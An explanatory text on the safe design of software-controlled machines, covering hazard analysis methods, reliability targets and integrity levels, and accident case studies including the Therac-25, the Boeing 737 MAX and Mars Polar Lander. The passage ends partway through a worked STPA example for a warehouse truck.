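# Safe design of software-controlled machines that can physically harm people or the environment

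## How software comes to cause physical harm

The safe design of software-controlled machines is a branch of engineering that aims to prevent injury to people and damage to the environment. It covers cars, aircraft, robots, medical devices and process plants in which a program directs motion or energy. Military, nuclear and aerospace engineers developed its principles, and the railway and process industries later adopted them. Much of the practice now follows IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard, or a related standard for one industry, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The results can be very good. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, equates this to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal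 accident.

Software causes physical harm only through its environment. The textbook chapter *Safety* explains that the danger arises when a program drives a motor or a valve, or when a person acts on what the program displays.

### The control loop

Engineers describe a software-controlled machine as a control loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Software combines the measurements into an estimate of the current situation, including, for instance, the machine's speed and its distance to nearby objects, and uses that estimate to compute commands. Actuators such as motors, brakes and valves turn the commands into force or flow. The physical process responds, the sensors measure the new situation, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

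A hypothetical driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) for 4,000 hours a year and must stop for people. Someone steps into its path 2,500 times a year, or roughly once every hour and a half of driving. The brakes start to act half a second after the person appears, then slow the truck by 1 m/s every second. The truck travels 1 m before it starts to slow and another 2 m while slowing, so it needs 3 m to stop. Anyone who steps out closer than that must get out of the way to avoid being hit.

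A fault at any point in the control loop can cause harm. Dirt can block the scanner, and worn brakes can lengthen the stopping distance from 3 m to 5 m. The software's internal picture of the warehouse needs the closest attention, because the software bases its commands on that picture, not on the actual warehouse. If the picture shows an aisle as empty when a person is standing in it, the software will keep the truck moving even if it has no coding errors.

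### Hazards, risks and failures

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. A truck driving towards a person without braking is in a hazardous state, even if the person jumps aside in time. Designers concentrate on hazards because they have some control over what the truck does but none over whether the person jumps aside.

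*Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so we can compare a rare reactor meltdown with a common car crash. No machine has zero risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to discuss what that level should be, and it differs between, say, a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military service.

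A *safety function* is an action the system must perform to prevent a hazard or make it harmless. For the truck, that means detecting a person and stopping. A *safe state* is a condition the system can enter in which the hazard is absent. The truck can reach a safe state by stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

Safety functions fail in two ways. A *random failure* is a hardware breakdown through wear or chance, such as a brake spring that snaps. Nobody can predict which spring will break next, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from the records of many trucks. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it happens whenever the same conditions occur. Suppose the truck's program loses a stop command whenever a battery alarm arrives in the same hundredth of a second. Every truck with that program has the flaw from its first day, but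 the flaw may stay hidden for years because the coincidence is rare and counting worn parts will not reveal it.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is the degree to which a system performs as specified, often expressed as the average time between failures. Engineers once had good reason to treat it as a stand-in for safety. Leveson (2017) explains in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a series of radiotherapy accidents, that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before use, which left only random wear-out as a cause of failure. This reasoning does not apply to software, which does not wear out and can rarely be tested exhaustively.

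*Safety* retells Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas, which shows that greater reliability doesn't always mean greater safety, even without software. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve may protect people better. Accidents can also happen while every component works as specified.

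A machine can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson and Turner (1993) describe such a case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The University of Chicago had a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-20, that it also used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble. The physicist Frank Borger traced the shutdowns to a software error triggered by certain unusual ways of editing the treatment data. The error endangered no patient on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, but the machine's successor, the Therac-25, had the same error and lacked those circuits.

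### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25 from late 1982 and installed eleven. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, correspondence and the files of regulators, chiefly the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They lacked detailed information about AECL's development process and had to infer much of it.

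A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, as the article's sidebar *Turntable Positioning* describes. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam to a harmless concentration. In X-ray mode, the beam passed through a target and a flattening filter, which absorbed so much that the machine needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A third position held only a mirror and a light for aiming. The main hazard was running the X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other positions, which would send a narrow, raw beam into the patient.

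Earlier machines guarded against this with interlocks, devices that physically block an action until a condition is met. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL chose not to carry all of them over to the Therac-25 and replaced many with software checks. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the code of an even older model. Its tasks ran concurrently and exchanged information through shared memory with almost no synchronization, so the outcome could depend on which task acted first, a defect called a race condition.

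On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. By then one task had read the original entry, loaded the X-ray settings and begun to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. A delay routine that ran several times during this wait should have checked for edits, but it cleared its own flag at the end of its first run and missed any edits after that. A separate task detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the turntable position matched the loaded settings.

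The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The reading was low because the beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose. The operator was used to the machine pausing for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same quick correction led to a second overdose at the same hospital, and that patient died within three weeks.

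A different error caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The set-up routine ran several hundred times while the operator prepared a treatment, and each pass added one to a stored number. The software checked the turntable only when that number was not zero. The number was stored in one byte, which can hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, with the turntable still in the aiming position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died that April.

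AECL's testing was unlikely to catch either error. The company mostly tested the complete machine and tested hardly any of the software by itself. Its quality assurance manager spoke of 2,700 hours of software testing, then told users this meant 2,700 hours of use. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. After the accident, AECL engineers ran it for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, but only after practising until he could type fast enough. Edward Miller of the FDA, whom Leveson and Turner quote, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that occurs only when an operator acts within such a short time. He concluded that designers must prevent such errors from having catastrophic results.

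The early reports should have alerted AECL to the danger, but it answered each one with a reason why an overdose could not have happened or a fix for something else. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, and AECL's engineers said no. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company suspected a faulty microswitch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch circuit and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff trusted that figure and looked for another cause, even X-raying her heating pad. AECL sent them two pages of reasons why the machine could not be responsible and added that it apparently knew of no similar cases. The rules then required manufacturers,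 but not hospitals, to report such injuries, so users learned of one another's accidents late and mostly by word of mouth.

Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused these first three overdoses, but their main conclusion does not depend on knowing that. Each repair removed one bug but left a machine in which the next bug could kill a patient, and in their view there is always another bug. The final corrections included a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

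### The safety life cycle

Coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, but Leveson and Turner trace most computer-related accidents to the requirements, where somebody left out a condition or misjudged the environment. Leveson later said this was true of almost all such accidents. The available figures show a smaller share. The British Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 control-system incidents for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). According to the trade publication FMLink, in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent, and design and implementation of 15 per cent. The sample is small, dates from 1995 or earlier and includes hardware faults, but here too the largest share of incidents originated before anyone wrote code. Engineers therefore spread safety work over the whole life of a product.

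The team starts with a *hazard analysis*, in which it lists the dangerous states and looks for what could cause each one. For the truck, the list might include driving at a person without braking and dropping a pallet. The team can miss causes that it leaves out of the analysis. AECL's 1983 study of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors, and it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" without justification.

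The team next sets a *risk target*, which fixes how dependable each safety function must be. If the truck's stopping function failed once in every 1,000 uses, 2,500 encounters a year would leave two or three people in front of a truck that does not brake, which few warehouses would accept. Leveson doubts that such numbers mean anything for software, because nobody can assign a probability to an unknown flaw. She points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which admits only verifiable evidence and had lost no submarine in its 54 years. That record shows that an organisation can manage without probabilities, but not that avoiding them kept the submarines safe.

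*Requirements* turn the target into testable statements, for example that the truck must stop within 3 m of where a person appears. In *design*, engineers choose the parts and safeguards that will meet those requirements. Leveson and Turner recommend that they treat software as a single component and ensure that no single software error can cause a catastrophe on its own. On the truck, a bumper switch could cut the motor current without relying on the program.

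The National Academies distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system was built to its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it is the right system for its intended purpose. Suppose the truck passes verification by stopping within the specified 3 m in all of 1,000 trials. It still fails validation if people in the real warehouse step out from between the racks 2 m ahead of it. The remedy is a new requirement. A lower speed limit in the aisles would solve the problem, because at 1 m/s, with the same delay and brakes, the truck needs only 1 m to stop.

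Many companies draw these steps as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. The purpose is to catch mistakes early, when they cost least to fix. *Operation* follows, and the safety work continues through maintenance, monitoring and updates. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20 per cent of the British incidents, and operation and maintenance of another 15 per cent. The first evidence of a missed hazard also appears during operation, often as a question from a puzzled customer. Leveson and Turner argue that the physicist's first telephone call from Marietta should have prompted an extensive investigation at AECL. He made that call in June 1985, nine months before the first overdose at Tyler.

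## Tracing component failures and setting reliability targets

Engineers have three long-established methods for working out how a machine could become dangerous. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from departures from normal operation, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from broken parts, and a fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works back to its causes. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, points out that all three date from when engineers built control systems mostly from mechanical and electrical components.

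### HAZOP

In a HAZOP, a team takes a design one section at a time and states what each section should do. It then pairs each quantity that matters, such as flow, level or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Each pair describes a possible deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would protect against it.

Suppose a chemical plant keeps acid in a tank beside a river. A program opens the inlet valve when the tank runs low and closes it when the tank is 90 per cent full. The harm to prevent is a spill into the river. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

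| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | The level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, so the program never closes the valve | The tank overflows | A separate float switch that closes the valve |
| Less level | The drain valve leaks | Acid seeps out while the program keeps refilling the tank | An alarm when inflow exceeds recorded use |
| Reverse flow | The delivery pump stops while the valve is open | Acid runs back and spills at the hose coupling | A non-return valve |
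| Other than acid | A driver connects a tanker of caustic soda | The liquids react, heat up and boil over | A different coupling for each chemical |

The leaking drain is the easiest of these to overlook, because the program tops up the tank and the level always looks normal.

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, recommends HAZOP for software once a detailed design exists, since the team has to know each function's parameters. The method finds deviations but does not rate their risk, and its success depends heavily on the moderator and the experts taking part. It is also poor at finding risks that arise from interactions between components. The VDA suggests fault trees for those risks, and a newer method, STPA, starts from the interactions.

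### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA team lists the parts of a machine, writes down the ways in which each could fail and follows each failure up to its effect on the whole machine. Three lines for the warehouse truck might read:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Dirt covers the window | The truck does not see the person | The scanner's self-test stops the truck |
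| Controller | The output sticks at "drive" | The truck ignores the scanner | Nobody would, until the next person steps out |
| Brake | A spring snaps | The truck coasts instead of braking | The daily brake test |

The stuck controller output is a *latent failure*, meaning it gives no sign when it occurs. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, calls for eliminating dangerous latent failures where possible. Where it is not possible, one accepted approach is to check often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000.

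Car makers rate each failure listed in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For years they multiplied the three ratings, each on a scale of 1 to 10, to decide what to fix first. This could put a fairly harmless fault (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) ahead of a deadly one that was rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40). In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

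An FMEA covers only the failures that analysts think of, and it normally considers them one at a time. The FAA considers it impracticable to examine every element of a modern microcircuit, so analysts describe failures of whole functions, such as "sends no stop command". They can make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of a chip has the worst effect.

### Fault trees

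A fault tree starts from a *top event*, such as "the truck fails to stop for a person", and branches down into its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together.

Teikari gives the example of two pumps that must keep a tank supplied for four hours. Either pump can do the job alone, so the top event occurs only if both fail, and the two pump failures sit under an AND gate. Each pump can fail in four ways, which sit under an OR gate. Any failure of one pump combined with any failure of the other empties the tank, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Engineers call these *minimal cut sets* because each contains only the failures needed to cause the top event. If one power supply fed both pumps, its loss would be a single-member cut set, and the tree would show that the second pump gave no protection against it.

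Engineers can also put probabilities into the tree. Suppose each of the eight basic failures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during the four hours. An OR gate adds small probabilities, so each pump has about a 4 in 1,000 chance of failing. An AND gate multiplies them, provided the failures are independent, so the chance that both pumps fail is about 16 in a million.

### How much risk is tolerable

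Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable so that designers know when to stop adding safeguards. None of these methods sets that limit, but there are two common rules for choosing it.

British law requires employers to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. They must add a safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as the most that workers should normally face, and it usually asks for no further reduction once the chance is below about 1 in a million a year.

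Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck aims for at most 10⁻⁵ deaths per truck per year, or one death in 100,000 truck-years. In a warehouse with 20 trucks and 40 workers, each worker's risk of being killed by a truck is then 5 in a million per year. That is far below the upper limit but above 1 in a million, so the company has to consider improvements. A second brake that halved the risk would prevent 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths over a truck's ten-year life. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, that benefit is worth £100. The company should therefore fit the brake if it costs £80 but could reasonably refuse if it costs £5,000.

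French railways instead require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The driverless truck would be compared with forklifts that have drivers. If those cause 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per truck per year in similar warehouses, the driverless truck's target is five times stricter than the rule requires. The rule is easy to explain, but it needs a predecessor with good records, and a dangerous predecessor sets a low standard. Because the rule compares overall safety, it also allows a new system to protect some people better and others worse.

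### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 turns tolerable risk into a requirement on each safety function. It grades the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and uses different measures for functions that act rarely and functions that act often:

| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
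| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Designers use the middle column for equipment that is rarely needed, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant, which may go unused for years. They use the right-hand column for the truck because it has to stop for someone 2,500 times a year.

They start from the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. They assume that one failed stop in 100 kills someone, because the truck is slow and most people will get out of its way. Dividing 10⁻⁵ by 0.01 gives 10⁻³ failed stops a year, or one per truck every thousand years. At 4,000 hours of driving a year, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ failed stops an hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

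The designers need to keep the target failure rate as well as the SIL. A stopping function that fails 9 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour is also within SIL 2, but its failure rate is more than three times the truck's target.

The result also depends on guesses about how people react. If one failed stop in ten is fatal, the target drops to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3. The calculation also assumes that someone takes the truck out of service after its first failed stop. If people jump aside and nobody reports the fault for a week, the truck will fail to stop about 50 times, and the expected number of deaths from each breakdown will be about 50 times higher.

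### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of the standard, has no explicit death rate. The manufacturer rates each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- *Exposure* runs from E1 (very rare driving situations) to E4 (situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time).
- *Controllability* runs from C1 (at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90 per cent could).

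A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed is rated S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. For that level, the standard recommends fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures an hour. If the manufacturer argued that nine drivers in ten could keep control, the hazard would be rated C2 and the level would drop to C.

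Aviation authorities classify a failure by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. The FAA allows these average probabilities:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
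| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share.

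These were rough estimates, and the FAA does not let manufacturers rely on the numbers alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Failures that might share a cause count as a single failure under this rule. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The missing number for software

The truck's designers can now check their design against the target. The truck fails to stop if the scanner, the controller or the brake fails, so the three sit under an OR gate and their rates add up:

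| Event | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| The scanner does not report a person | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The controller's hardware sends no stop command | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The brake does not act | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **The truck fails to stop** | **2.3 × 10⁻⁷** |

The total is 8 per cent below the target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the design passes. The failure rates come from records of worn and broken hardware and do not cover mistakes in the program.

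Such a mistake could easily use up the margin. In the earlier example, a stop command is lost when a battery alarm arrives in the same hundredth of a second. If the alarm goes off 200 times a year at random moments, the command would be lost about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or 9 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. The real total would then be 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the truck would miss its target. If hard braking tended to set off the alarm, the two would coincide far more often.

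Engineers can do this calculation only after they have found the mistake, and then they will correct it. Until then, they do not know whether a mistake exists or what would trigger it. The VDA therefore states that there are no statistically sound failure probabilities for software functions, and it recommends fault trees for software mainly to find critical paths.

Standards deal with this gap by prescribing how to develop the software. IEC 61508 recommends more specification, review and testing techniques at higher integrity levels, and recommends them more strongly. Critics object that this measures effort, not reliability. SIL 3 hardware has an estimated failure rate below one failure per ten million hours, but nobody has shown that the demanding development process used for SIL 3 software achieves that rate.

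Defenders usually reply that the levels were never meant to measure software. Exhaustive testing isn't feasible for complex systems, so the FAA instead accepts "development assurance", a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors. Doing more of these activities makes sense where an error could do more damage, and the FAA says experience in service has shown the overall approach to be acceptable.

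Aviation's record partly supports the reply. The record reflects fail-safe design, maintenance and trained pilots as well as careful programming, so engineers cannot tell from it how much the programming process contributes. An engineer who has followed a SIL 2 process still has no figure for software failure to enter in the fault tree.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If pilots can recognise a failure and responding to it does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will respond correctly. This assumption can determine how severe the failure appears, which in turn determines how much analysis and protection it gets.

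### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a pilot reversed the movement with the trim switches and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

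Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classed this failure as "major" in normal flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing expected pilots to notice the stabilizer moving, hold the nose up with the control column and trim the aircraft level again. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the electric trim.

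The classification determined how thoroughly Boeing had to analyse a failure. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that a "major" failure did not require an FMEA or a fault tree, which were compulsory only for the two higher classes. Nor did it require a second sensor. Boeing had analysed the sensors as part of the air data system, where it judged the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other too improbable to matter. An FMEA could have revealed that one false reading was enough to activate MCAS.

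The assumption about pilots was also weaker than it looked. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, examined it. FAA guidance for test pilots often allowed one second to recognise a failure and three to react, and manufacturers had come to assume these times in their designs. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it only a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot did not react, MCAS would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

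The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the failure. According to CBS News's account of the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing reports over several years noted the result, but the company did not tell the FAA or its customers.

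In its simulator tests for the hazard assessment, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, according to the NTSB. The test pilots therefore saw none of the other warnings that a false reading would set off in flight. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included movement to the limit of MCAS's authority, but the KNKT found that Boeing never considered the full 2.5 degrees in them.

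On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a misaligned replacement sensor on the left side, which read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few movements, after which the pull needed on the column exceeded 100 pounds, over the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

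A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They also faced several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim, and they completed the flight trimming by hand. Recovery was therefore possible, but it did not follow the quick sequence Boeing had assumed.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The recorded data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim after two MCAS movements. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

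In both accidents MCAS responded to a high sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to, so better programming would not have helped, but a higher severity class might have. A "hazardous" rating would have required an FMEA and a fault tree, and the KNKT concluded that, with that rating, Boeing should have avoided relying on one sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design because it allowed a single failure to bring down the aircraft.

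Boeing did rate the failure "hazardous" in some less common flight conditions, where the limit was 10⁻⁷. It met that limit partly by multiplying the failure's probability by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. MCAS itself then had to meet only a looser limit of 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for selecting test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice.

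Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it to lower speeds and increasing how far it could move the stabilizer. Pilots tried the revised version in a simulator in 2016, and Boeing kept the original classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the FAA knew too little about the function to judge it independently.

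After the accidents, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they show a steep angle. The FAA (2022) concluded that the repeated nose-down commands were the only effect of the sensor failure that prevented continued safe flight. It now rates the same sensor failure as "major", the class Boeing originally gave to unwanted MCAS activation. This time the rating draws on simulator tests with airline crews and the service history of similar failures in the previous 737 model.

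The FAA also tested a proposal to let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. In 42 simulator trials, the pilots could not pull the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave the seat. Reaching for the breaker also distracted them too much from their main duties. The FAA rejected the proposal because pulling the breaker was riskier than the noise.

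The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to modernise its safety assessment rules, following advice an expert group gave in 2001. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced new rules in August 2024. Under the accompanying guidance, manufacturers have to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond to it in time. If crews cannot do both, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

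## Finding hazards in the control structure

The 737 MAX crashes began with a faulty sensor, but some accidents happen without any faulty part. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe several in a handbook for safety engineers. In one, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut, as they are designed to do when an aircraft is in the air. The pilots expected them to open and raised the engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it ran into a highway embankment.

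In a less harmful case, rental cars halted the car ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson argues that safety depends on control. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a set of controllers, each of which commands something and receives feedback about it. A controller can be a program, a pilot or an organisation such as air traffic control. It must keep the system within safety constraints, for example a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which is possible even when every part works as designed. Feedback may be missing, or a controller's picture of the situation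 may be wrong.

Fault trees and FMEA are poorly suited to accidents that do not stem from a component failure, because analysts using them divide the machine into parts, study how each part fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. They say hundreds of accidents did not stem from a component failure, but they do not estimate what share of all accidents that is.

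### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land near the planet's south pole. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work from designs and tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA, and its review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names a premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board had little doubt about this, although it could not rule out six other explanations.

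Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 m, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In tests, the jolt of unfolding typically produced a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to give two positive readings, after which the software recorded a touchdown and never cleared it.

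At an altitude of 40 m, the software began to act on the sensors. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position, but the false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so they passed. The software had stored that signal as a touchdown, so it then shut down the engines. By JPL's calculation, the lander was descending at 13 m/s when the engines shut down and hit the ground at about 22 m/s, instead of the planned 2.4 m/s.

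The engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced false signals. The system requirements therefore prohibited any use of the sensor data above a set height, at first 12 m and later 40 m, but did not include the reason. The prohibition was lost when the contractor, Lockheed Martin, turned the system requirements into a software specification. As a result, the programmers were not told to discard early signals, and the testers had no such requirement to test. The software started reading the sensors that early as a precaution, because a sudden increase in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. The team preparing the next lander corrected the error with one line of code.

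Leveson and Thomas present this as a loss in which no component failed. JPL's board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented", which sounds like a component failure. Both descriptions are defensible, because the program violated the system requirements but met the specification its programmers received.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander supports newer methods less than it first appears to, because a fault tree had included the event that destroyed the spacecraft. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to build a fault tree for Mars Polar Lander's landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but they were satisfied by Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software. A test might have revealed the problem. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss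 (1998)* (2001) notes that engineers corrected the wiring after a full test of the unfolding legs and did not repeat the test.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding inadequate control before an accident. A team could apply its four steps to the warehouse truck as follows.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The main loss is a worker's death or injury. One hazard is that the truck moves towards a person when it has too little room to stop. Another is that the truck blocks an escape route during a fire. This one is easy to miss because standing still is supposed to be the truck's safe state.

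Next, the team draws the control structure, including the people in it. Suppose a supervisor at a desk watches all 20 trucks on a screen, and the building's fire alarm can stop every truck at once:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Picture of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Stop, resume, change route | Status messages on the screen | Why a truck has stopped |
| Truck's program | Drive, steer, brake | Scanner, wheel speed | Where people are in the aisle |
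| Fire alarm | Stop all trucks | Smoke detectors | A truck at rest is harmless |

In the third step the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "brake", the results might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not brake for a person 3 m ahead |
| Given in the wrong situation | The program brakes in the doorway of a fire exit during an evacuation |
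| Given too early, too late or out of order | The program brakes a second late, so the truck needs 5 m to stop instead of 3 m |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The program releases the brake while the person is still in the way |

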